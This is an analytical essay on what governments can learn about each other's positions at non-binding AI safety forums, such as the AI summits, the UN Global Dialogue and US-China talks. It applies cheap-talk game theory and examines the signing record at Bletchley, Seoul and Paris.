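# Non-binding international AI safety dialogues as venues for learning other governments' positions

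## What are these forums, and what does a government commit to by attending?

Since 2023, governments have met often to discuss the risks and governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They meet at a series of summits that moves between countries, at the United Nations, in talks between the United States and China, and at separate summits on military uses. Academics and former officials from rival countries also meet privately. Much of the discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Almost nothing said at these meetings creates a legal duty.

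By attending these forums, a government may learn what other governments want, what they would accept, and which of them might make useful partners. Whether it does depends partly on who attends and what attending commits them to. This is a narrower question than whether the meetings make AI safer or will lead to a treaty.

### The forums

| Forum | Began | Who may attend | Who usually speaks | What it produces |
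|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | November 2023, Bletchley Park; then Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026); next in Geneva, June 2027 | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society, at the host's invitation | Heads of government, ministers, company executives | A declaration that governments may sign; voluntary pledges by companies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Founded August 2025; first session July 2026, Geneva; next in New York, May 2027 | All 193 UN members, plus companies, academics and civil society | Ministers, ambassadors, senior officials | A summary by two co-chairs |
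| US-China official talks | May 2024, Geneva | The two governments | Presidents, cabinet members, senior officials | Separate readouts (each government's own published summary); now and then an agreed step |
| Track 2 meetings | No single date; on AI, some years before the end of 2024 | Private experts whom a think tank or university invites | Academics, former officials, retired officers | Recommendations and private reports to officials |
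| REAIM summits on military AI | February 2023, The Hague | Governments, plus companies, academics and civil society | Foreign and defence ministers, officers, researchers | A call to action that governments may endorse |

The summit series has no formal structure. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) described it as an improvised sequence that depends heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. The format therefore changes with the host. India's summit ran for five days, from 16 to 20 February 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Switzerland To Host 2027 Edition Of AI Global Summit*, 2026). Heads of state and ministers held a working session there, where the Swiss president offered Geneva as the next venue. The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss communications office (BAKOM, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*,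 2026). Switzerland plans no meeting of heads of state and government there, to limit costs (Blick, *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

The UN Dialogue is meant to be more regular. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution behind it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting has a high-level segment for governments, thematic discussions, and a report from a panel of 40 scientists. Delegations that want to speak in the thematic discussions register beforehand under UN procedure. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counted delegations from 163 countries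 and more than 60 ministers at the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office.

The United States and China first held official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 the two presidents took up the subject. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng laid the groundwork for the September meeting, where the two sides agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

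Diplomats sort such contacts by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. Track 2 talks are between private experts only, though many are former officials and some still have influence with their government. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Track 2 talks are useful because participants can explore ideas that their governments are unable or unwilling to discuss in public. The practice is much older than worries about AI. The National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit that runs several of these dialogues, has taken part in policy exchanges since 1972, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

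REAIM stands for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. Military AI needs its own venue because the General Assembly limited the UN Dialogue to non-military matters. The first REAIM summit produced a Call to Action in 2023, several months before the Bletchley Park summit. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, drew partly on his own attendance at REAIM and UN meetings, so an academic can attend. He argues that the mixed guest list is misleading because companies and campaigners have seats, but states still decide the agenda, negotiate the text and control what happens to it afterwards.

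### What "non-binding" means, and what it still costs

A non-binding text creates no legal duty, so a government that breaks its word may only lose goodwill or face some embarrassment. Companies' pledges at the Seoul summit are a comparable case. Sixteen frontier model developers pledged to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the Paris summit. After the deadline, a civil society tracker judged that six had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, and the ITU's account lists no penalty beyond the poor ratings.

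The term "non-binding" describes a promise, whereas a low-commitment venue is a meeting that a government can attend, speak at and leave without taking on any duty, whether or not anyone there drafts a text. The UN Dialogue is a very clear example, because nothing in its founding resolution obliges a government that attends to do anything later. When a reporter asked the organisers on the opening day whether to expect a joint statement, Griselda López of El Salvador, one of the two co-chairs, pointed instead to the summary that the co-chairs would write and to a voluntary hub where governments and others register AI projects already under way (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, machine transcript). The summary is not binding either. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence", none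 of which names a country.

Governments still have to commit resources to attend, much of them for preparation, which probably weighs most on small foreign ministries. Within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 met in France, the UN Dialogue and two other UN technology events took place in Geneva, and China held its own AI conference in Shanghai. The UN Dialogue alone followed six months of consultations with over 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. UN rules required a government that wanted to co-chair a thematic discussion to apply through a minister or someone of similar rank. The UN General Assembly also encouraged donors to pay travel costs for delegates from developing countries, evidently because it thought these costs might keep some of them away. Hosts pay far more. Switzerland expects the main event in Geneva to cost around 6 million Swiss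 francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Attending can also be politically awkward for a government. President Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. A government that takes this position would have to justify to its own public sending a cabinet member to a UN session on AI governance. But staying away has disadvantages too. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, and President Xi used that summit to promote a World AI Cooperation Organization based in China. Rivals can also refuse to meet as a punishment. Military talks between Washington and Beijing stopped after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan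 in 2022. When refusing to meet is a punishment, agreeing to meet is a kind of concession, even if nobody promises anything at the meeting.

Finally, governments that attend may face pressure to sign a declaration. Summits usually end with one, and a delegation must either sign it or explain its refusal, as the United States and the United Kingdom had to do in Paris in 2025. Participants in the UN Dialogue did not face this choice in 2026, but they may soon, because the resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second session to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. Track 2 participants feel the least pressure. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy who joined several such meetings in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people there speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

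### Four things a government may want to learn

Suppose that governments are discussing a scheme to warn each other of serious AI incidents. One announces that it wants notice of every incident within a day, which is its stated position. Its bottom line, the least it would accept, is notice within a week, and only for incidents that cross borders. Its technical capability includes whether its engineers could detect such an incident. It may also have an internal division, with its foreign ministry in favor of the scheme and its security service opposed. Another government might learn any one of these without learning the other three.

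Meetings can reveal governments' stated positions. This is useful because many governments have never published a view on most of the questions that frontier AI raises, and officials have to form one when a question is on the agenda. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, López's co-chair, recalled the UN Secretary-General telling them that until recently more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs. For some of those countries, a speech in Geneva may well be the first position on record.

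A government's bottom line is harder to learn, because a government that discloses the least it would accept will probably be offered exactly that. A meeting might still expose part of it. Officials can have people who do not speak for them raise an idea, then watch how the other side reacts. Sarah Beran, who was the senior China official on the US National Security Council, told KPBS that the US government did this after military talks broke off in 2022. In Track 2 meetings, American participants suggested at what level and on which topics the talks might resume, and officials then took the ideas back into formal channels and negotiated. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in another such dialogue, said these dialogues can make policy circles more aware of the other side's red lines. Both work for organisations that run Track 2 meetings, so they may overstate the meetings' value.

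Diplomatic meetings are a poor way to learn about another country's technical capability, because many diplomats do not know the details and those who do have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Governments also have better sources. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's judgement in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He inferred this from a shortage of Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. The inference may be wrong, but it did not require a meeting. Meetings can still reveal a little about capability. Bessent expected the new US-China dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), and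 such methods reveal something about the people who use them. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has heard Chinese participants in Track 2 meetings concede that they are not at parity in some areas, though this could equally be candour or a way of presenting China as the weaker party.

A government's internal divisions may show in a meeting through who attends, who stays silent and who contradicts a colleague, but they often come out elsewhere first. Bessent had aired his differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions before he played them down on television. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing already understood that divisions within the administration were driving the newest restrictions. The Chinese government quarrels in public much less, so Washington could plausibly learn more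 about the other side's divisions from a meeting than Beijing would.

### Why published documents are not enough

Anyone can read governments' AI strategies and leaders' speeches without attending a forum, but official texts on AI resemble one another. Natorski examined agreed documents from the UN, the OECD, the G7, REAIM and NATO, among others, and found that they all describe AI as opening a new era, arriving inevitably, and bringing both opportunities and risks. National strategies can be blunter than these collective texts. But when a government says only that AI has benefits and dangers, readers can't tell how much of the benefits it would give up to avoid the dangers.

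Strategies also state a government's aims but not the trades it would accept, because it has little reason to publish what it would concede if a rival conceded something first. Readers cannot ask a document follow-up questions, and documents go out of date. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations of its AI Act for high-risk systems by 16 months, so anyone still relying on the original timetable would have misjudged what the EU was prepared to enforce. In a meeting, an official can at least say whether last year's strategy still holds.

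Readouts do little to fill this gap because each government chooses what to include in its own. After the talks in New York in September 2026, Bessent described an American proposal for a mechanism to share information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Chinese state news agency called the discussion of trade candid and constructive and gave few details about AI, as Infostart reported in *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Other governments could not learn from these two accounts how the Chinese delegation had answered the proposal.

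## Can a government learn anything from statements that cost nothing to make?

An official who sat in on the New York talks would know what the Chinese delegation replied, but would still have to judge whether the delegation meant it. Most statements at AI meetings are cheap talk, meaning that they cost the speaker nothing to make and nobody can check them at the time. Economists and political scientists have studied cheap talk for more than forty years. They conclude that listeners can sometimes learn from it, and that how much they learn depends mainly on how far the speaker's interests differ from their own.

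### The sceptical case

The best-known reason for doubt comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which asks why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two states must divide $100, and each would lose $20 by fighting. If both know that the odds are even, each expects $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy them. In principle they could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they often can't, because each government has private information about its strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. A government that looks stronger or more determined than it is gets a better settlement.

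Fearon then allowed one of the states to make an announcement. In his model, state A decides how much of something to seize, and state B either accepts the loss or goes to war. A does not know how much a war would hurt B. Before A moves, B may announce anything it likes without penalty. Unless A chooses its demands at random, the announcement has no effect. If A seized less after hearing a particular warning, B would give that warning whether or not it intended to fight. A knows this, so it ignores the warning.

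His main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to say the same thing if it had been bluffing. The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because the question would have shown how far Germany supported Austria's plans. So a government may learn little from a meeting partly because it avoids questions that would reveal its own position.

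The same problem affects talks on AI. A government that wants its rivals to slow down has reason to say that it is willing to slow down too, whatever it plans to do.

But Fearon's result assumes that B wants A to seize as little as possible, however strong or weak B is, and this does not always hold. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the general rule: if every kind of speaker wants the same response from the listener, cheap talk conveys nothing. It can convey something when different kinds of speaker want different responses. Fearon accepts in a footnote that costless announcements matter in some bargaining, for example by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously.

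There are also objections to how much Fearon's argument explains. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that secrets and reasons to bluff are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, since governments have both in many disputes that they settle peacefully. Fearon's second explanation for war is that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, considers this the larger danger in a race to build superintelligent AI. If that is right, a government could learn exactly what its rival would accept and still have no deal it could rely on.

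### When the speaker has no reason to lie

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a hiring example to show when words alone are enough. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the company hiring does not. It has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally enjoys only the job that suits her, she will tell the truth, and the company can safely believe her. Farrell and Rabin call her message self-signalling, because she wants the company to believe it only if it is true. If instead the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

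Some questions at an AI meeting resemble the first case. A ministry with no staff able to test a frontier model gains little by pretending otherwise if other governments are offering training. Most governments will also answer honestly when asked which languages a shared test should cover. Asking whether a government takes catastrophic risk seriously is closer to the second case, since nearly every government would like others to think it does.

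When a government says what it intends to do, the listener can also ask whether that government would still want to keep its word if it thought everyone believed it. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this test self-committing. They compare two games that differ in what each player would do if it were sure the other would cooperate.

In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. A promise to work hard is neither self-committing nor self-signalling, because each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, that hunter gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects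 the other to hunt stag wants to do the same. But it is not self-signalling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talking would help a good deal in practice.

In either game, a government would say "we will hold back from dangerous training runs if you do." If it would race ahead even when certain that its rival would hold back, the offer means nothing. If it is racing only because it expects its rival to race, the offer may be worth hearing, but the rival can't tell from the offer alone which kind of government is making it.

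Technical standards are an easier subject because two governments that each prefer their own method for testing models may still prefer a common method to none. In such situations, Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, costless talk achieves partial coordination, but cannot achieve complete coordination if there is even a small conflict over which option to choose.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

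*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the cases in between, where the speaker wants to mislead the listener only to a limited degree. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof of one of the paper's theorems, but the theorem still holds.

Let x be the speaking government's true willingness to accept restraint on frontier AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The listener considers every value equally likely. It acts on its estimate of x, so it wants the estimate to equal x. The speaker wants the estimate to equal x + b, where b, its bias, is how much more willing it would like to look than it is. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the value it prefers. Both sides know b.

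The speaker cannot convey the exact value of x. If the listener believed whatever number it heard, the speaker would say x + b. If the listener subtracted b to allow for this, the speaker would say x + 2b. As Farrell and Rabin point out, this argument rules out only precise statements. If the listener recognises just a few messages, each covering a broad range of x, the smallest available exaggeration may be larger than the speaker wants.

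Suppose that each message places x between two cut-offs. The listener's best estimate is then the midpoint of that range. For the arrangement to hold, a speaker exactly at a cut-off must be indifferent between the message for the range below and the message for the range above, since otherwise speakers near that point would switch. So the estimate that this speaker would like best must lie halfway between the two midpoints. For three neighbouring cut-offs c₁, c₂ and c₃, this gives

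c₂ + b = ½ × [(c₁ + c₂)/2 + (c₂ + c₃)/2]

which rearranges to

c₃ − c₂ = (c₂ − c₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N messages and the lowest range has width L, the widths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1:

N × L + 2b × N × (N − 1) = 1

Because L must be greater than zero, N messages are possible only if 2b × N × (N − 1) is less than 1.

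With b = 1/20, this quantity is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest range has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the next two have widths of about 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-offs are near 0.133 and 0.467. The listener's three possible estimates are about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A government whose true willingness is 0.1 wants the listener to believe it is 0.15. The smallest exaggeration available is 0.3, which is further from 0.15 than 0.067 is, so the government admits that its willingness is low.

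The drop in the variance of x measures how much the listener has learned. Before any message, the variance is 1/12. A message that narrows x to a range of width w leaves a variance of w²/12, and the speaker sends it with probability w. The average share of the original variance that remains is therefore the sum of the cubes of the widths. For b = 1/20 that is 0.002 + 0.037 + 0.152, or about 0.19, so the messages remove about 81% of the variance. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

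| Speaker's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

If the speaker's bias, b, is at least 1/4 of the scale, the speaker says the same thing whatever the truth, so the listener learns nothing. But with a bias of 1/8, the listener can still remove more than half of its uncertainty, measured as variance. This is the main reason not to dismiss what governments say merely because they have an interest in saying it.

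Admissions of low willingness are more precise than claims of high willingness. With b = 1/20, the lowest message narrows x to about an eighth of the scale, while the highest covers more than half of it. The speaker always wants to push the estimate upwards, so a speaker at a cut-off would choose the higher message unless it raised the estimate too far above what the speaker wants. The higher message must therefore cover a wide range. A delegation that says its government will accept hardly any restraint thus tells its listeners much more than one that declares strong support for restraint.

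This pattern depends on the direction of the bias. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the same algebra with the bias reversed and finds that each range is narrower than the one below it. A government negotiating over who should bear the burden of restraint may prefer to look reluctant, because others might then offer it more. In that case, its admissions of willingness are the precise messages. To interpret a statement, a listener therefore needs some idea of how the speaker wants to look, which may change with the setting. The same minister may want to look generous at a summit but reluctant in a bilateral negotiation.

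Another assumption is that the speaker already knows x, which seems doubtful for governments that only recently began to consider frontier AI. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a speaker who has to choose what to find out before speaking. In that model, high claims can be more precise than low ones.

Vagueness hurts the speaker as much as the listener. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that, in this case, the listener's average loss is the variance that remains, and the speaker's is the same variance plus b². The listener allows for the bias, so the speaker does not raise the estimate on average. Both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, but they may not reach it, because there is always another, called babbling, in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell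 and Rabin consider babbling absurd where people share a language and have no incentive to lie, but it is perhaps more plausible between governments that have learned to treat each other's statements as propaganda.

The theory does reasonably well in tests. In laboratory experiments, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that speakers conveyed less as their interests moved away from the listener's, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but still revealed more of the truth than the theory allows. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online sales in which buyers could haggle. Items listed at exact multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They suggest that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept less for a quick sale, and that other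 sellers don't imitate them because they don't want the lower offers. This suggests that people can credibly signal flexibility when doing so also has a disadvantage for them. But foreign ministries draft diplomats' statements, so diplomats may not be as frank as students in a laboratory or online sellers.

### What a signature conveys

Governments at a summit also reveal something by signing or refusing to sign its declaration. This yes-or-no message is crude, but that is not always a weakness. Kawamura, who studied consultations before public decisions, found that yes-or-no messages are robust when the main problem is that people exaggerate.

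Signing a non-binding text may still harm a government, for instance by drawing criticism at home. If signing harms opponents of the text more than supporters, it is to some degree a costly signal, an act that a government with other aims would find too harmful to copy. Sobel explains the principle with the economist Michael Spence's model of education. An employer can learn about a worker's ability from a degree if studying is easier for able workers, even if the course teaches them nothing useful. Fearon lists the usual ways of sending such signals in foreign policy: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, stationing troops abroad, and making statements that would embarrass a leader at home if they proved false. For AI, a comparable signal might be a law that restricts the leading companies in a government's own country.

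How much others can learn from a government's signature depends on how specific the text is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a government supports strict limits on frontier AI, and that supporters sign 95% of the time. Opponents can sign a vague text without much discomfort, and do so 85% of the time, but they sign a specific text only 20% of the time.

In a hypothetical group of 200 such governments, 100 are supporters. With the vague text, 95 supporters and 85 opponents sign, so supporters make up 53% of the signatories (95 of 180) and 25% of those that refuse (5 of 20). With the specific text, 95 supporters and 20 opponents sign, so supporters make up 83% of the signatories (95 of 115) and 6% of those that refuse (5 of 85).

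| Text | Chance of support after a signature | Chance of support after a refusal | Share of governments that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Specific | 83% | 6% | 42.5% |

A signature on the vague text changes the estimate by only three percentage points, while a refusal changes it by 25 points but is rare. By the measure used for the messages in the Crawford-Sobel model, the decision to sign or refuse removes about 3% of the variance for the vague text and about 58% for the specific text. A host that makes a declaration vaguer to collect more signatures therefore makes each signature less informative.

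The example may overstate the value of the specific text, because it assumes that supporters sign it just as often. Some supporters would refuse because they objected to a particular clause or to the host. If only 60% of supporters signed, a signatory would have a 75% chance of being a supporter, and the chance that a refusing government was a supporter would rise from 6% to 33%. Real refusals, such as those in Paris in 2025, therefore need interpreting.

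*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers speakers who have a reason not to lie, such as the risk of exposure. They still exaggerate, and those near the top of the scale all make the same claim. When every minister at a summit declares the strongest possible commitment to safety, a listener cannot tell the most committed governments from those that are only fairly committed.

A government can sometimes make a statement credible by proving it. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show how well she plays by playing, but she can't show that she plays no better than that, since she may be holding back. If everyone agrees that more skill is better and nobody can lie, listeners can learn even from silence. The best pianists perform to distinguish themselves from the rest, then the next best do, until listeners assume that anyone who won't play is bad. Similarly, a state institute that has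 found a dangerous flaw in a model could prove its competence by describing the flaw. This reasoning fails when a government would rather hide how good it is, as it often would with military systems.

### What diplomacy adds

In Fearon's model, two governments dispute a single issue once. Diplomats usually deal with several issues at a time and will meet again. Both can make their statements more informative, within limits.

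Sobel describes a model by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a speaker cannot credibly report how large either of two quantities is, but can credibly report which is larger. In the incident-warning scheme from earlier, every government might want a relaxed deadline and a short list of incidents that it must report, so its complaints about either one would tell the others little. But if it says that the deadline matters more, it invites the others to give way on the deadline and press it on the list, which it will want only if the deadline does matter more to it.

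In *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (2011), the political scientist Robert Trager applied similar reasoning to disputes between adversaries and argued that costless private statements can convey information when several issues are in play. The main objection is that a government can truthfully say which issue it cares about more and still conceal the least it would accept on both. The method also requires governments to be willing to trade one issue against another, and ministries often keep issues separate.

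Trager's earlier paper, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), argued that threats can be credible even in private because they may damage relations. A threatened government may build up its arms or look for new allies, so a government that cares little about an issue has reason not to make a threat. The argument works less well when relations are already so bad that little is left to damage. It also applies far better to threats than to reassurances, because telling a rival that one means no harm carries no comparable risk. In talks on AI safety, governments often most want to assess reassurances.

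Whether a statement is public also matters. A leader may be punished at home for backing down from a public commitment, which gives other governments some reason to believe it. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) argues that private threats can work as well as public ones, because the other side can yield without being humiliated in front of its own public. But secrecy also removes the domestic penalty for bluffing, so a government that hears a private threat must have some other reason to take it seriously, such as the risk to relations that Trager describes.

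Public and private statements can also differ because a speaker wants to impress two audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can either keep a speaker honest or prevent honest communication with the first. A minister might want to exaggerate her country's strictness to foreign governments and its permissiveness to technology investors. If both audiences are listening, she can't do both, so she may as well be accurate. But a minister who would tell a foreign colleague in private that her government could accept inspections may not say so in front of voters who dislike the idea. Which effect is stronger depends on what the two audiences want, so there is no general reason to prefer open sessions to closed ones.

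Repeated meetings also give governments a reason to be honest. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that lasting international institutions give governments information about one another and make reputations matter. A government that misleads others this year will find them less willing to believe it next year. Fearon accepts the point, but only where governments meet often enough in similar enough situations. George Downs and Michael Jones went further in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), arguing that a state has several reputations and may be reliable on trade but not on arms control. Others could then infer little about how a government will behave on AI from its good record elsewhere. And it may take years before anyone can tell whether a statement about future restraint was honest, by which time another party may be in office.

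### Why governments choose informal agreements

Governments often choose informal agreements over treaties, even if specific and costly commitments would reveal more about each other's positions. Their reasons have little to do with learning. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson explained that governments prefer informal agreements when they want to act quickly, avoid ratification, keep terms out of public view or be able to change them later. These advantages are considerable for a technology that changes within months. Lipson also recognised that an agreement that is easy to change is easy to abandon. This attracts governments that never intended to comply, so other governments learn less when a government joins an informal agreement than when it ratifies a treaty.

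Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treated the choice between hard and soft law as a matter of degree. Agreements differ in how far they oblige governments, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to third parties. A weaker agreement is easier to negotiate, requires governments to give up less sovereignty, and lets them find out how an arrangement works before they commit further. The specific text in the signing example is more precise than the vague one but no more binding. A non-binding declaration can therefore be informative if it is specific enough.

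Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argued in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that when governments disagree about who should gain, they may promote soft rules in one forum to weaken hard rules in another. A government that supports a voluntary AI code may be taking a first step towards regulation or trying to prevent it, and other governments cannot tell which from its support alone.

Felicity Vabulas and Snidal extended the argument from agreements to organisations in *Organization without Delegation* (2013). They studied groups such as the G20, whose members meet regularly without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. Governments use such groups partly to keep their autonomy and closer control over information. That privacy may encourage members to speak frankly to one another, but governments outside the group have to rely on the members' readouts, and without a secretariat there may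 be no independent record to check them against.

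## What have the multilateral AI meetings revealed about governments' positions?

Governments learned little from what another government did at an AI summit or the UN Dialogue if an attentive reader of its earlier strategies and speeches could have predicted it. When they did learn something, they may still not have known why the government acted as it did. Most behaviour looks predictable afterwards, so the most useful evidence is what specialists wrote at the time.

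Governments also learn different things at different stages. Officials who negotiate a text hear objections that nobody else hears. Delegates at the meeting hear speeches, most of them public, and talk privately. Once the list of signatories is published, anyone can read it, including governments that did not attend.

| Meeting | What happened | What a reader knew beforehand | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
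| Bletchley Park, 2023 | China endorsed a declaration on frontier AI risks | President Xi had just called for AI to stay under human control | Mostly |
| Seoul, 2024 | China attended but did not sign | China had signed at Bletchley Park but disliked exclusive groups | Not reliably |
| Paris, 2025 | The United States refused to sign | The new administration had revoked its predecessor's AI order | Partly |
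| Paris, 2025 | The United Kingdom refused to sign | It had founded the summit series and favoured AI regulation | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | The United States rejected global governance of AI | It had often said so | Yes |
| Geneva, 2026 | The United States, the EU and China gave their statements | All three had taken similar positions before | Yes |
| Geneva, 2026 | Governments ranked capacity-building above safety | Developing countries had long asked for help | Partly |

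### China at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The United Kingdom and the United States led the first summit, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024). The EU and 28 countries, including China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

This would have been hard to guess from China's domestic rules. Brookings describes the country's 2023 regulations on generative AI as dealing with content, training data, misinformation and social stability. But two weeks before the summit, Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries. A reader of that document could have predicted that China would endorse general language about risk, though it was harder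 to predict that China would do so at an event led by Britain and the United States, which some British politicians did not want it to attend.

Nearly three years after the signature, specialists still disagreed about how seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk. Tanner and colleagues summarised a forum of AI policy specialists in July 2026 at which some participants thought that Chinese policymakers would take such risks seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought that recent American actions and new models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

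Six months after Bletchley Park, China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Brookings called the reason "not entirely clear" but suggested that Beijing might be reluctant to join arrangements it considered Western-centric.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, offers a check on this guess. China signed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), in which the signatories praised the Seoul summit and supported AI based on human rights. So China can't have objected very strongly to the Seoul meeting itself, or to human rights language in a non-binding text.

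The chairs and the commitments had both changed by the Paris summit. France and India chaired it, and the signatories committed to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel and named the World AI Conference, which China hosts, among the next milestones. In Seoul, the signatories had agreed to create or expand AI safety institutes, and a smaller group of ten countries and the EU had agreed to build a network of them. These changes fit the guess that China objected to a Western-led process, but they would also fit a narrower objection to the institutes.

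A government may also be missing from a statement because the organisers never asked it to join. Outsiders can't tell from the names on the Seoul statement about the network which governments declined and which were never asked.

Beijing did allow a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, to sign the companies' safety pledge in Seoul. Brookings thought this was probably a test to help Chinese regulators find out what signing would involve for the country's leading AI firms. If so, other governments could infer that Beijing was still undecided about such pledges. Xi's warning about exclusive groups might have been a better guide to what Beijing did in Seoul than its signature at Bletchley, which did not amount to acceptance of the whole summit process.

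### Who signed in Paris

Sources disagree about how many signed the Paris statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories. The official lists explain part of the difference. The Élysée's press release of 11 February numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, so it names only 57. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, and also includes the EU and the African Union Commission.

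The Élysée's release also names 15 organisations, from the UN to the AI company Hugging Face. The figure of 64 probably comes from adding the first six, which are intergovernmental bodies, to the 58 numbered lines. Cambodia may have joined late. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée said on the day that more countries could still sign.

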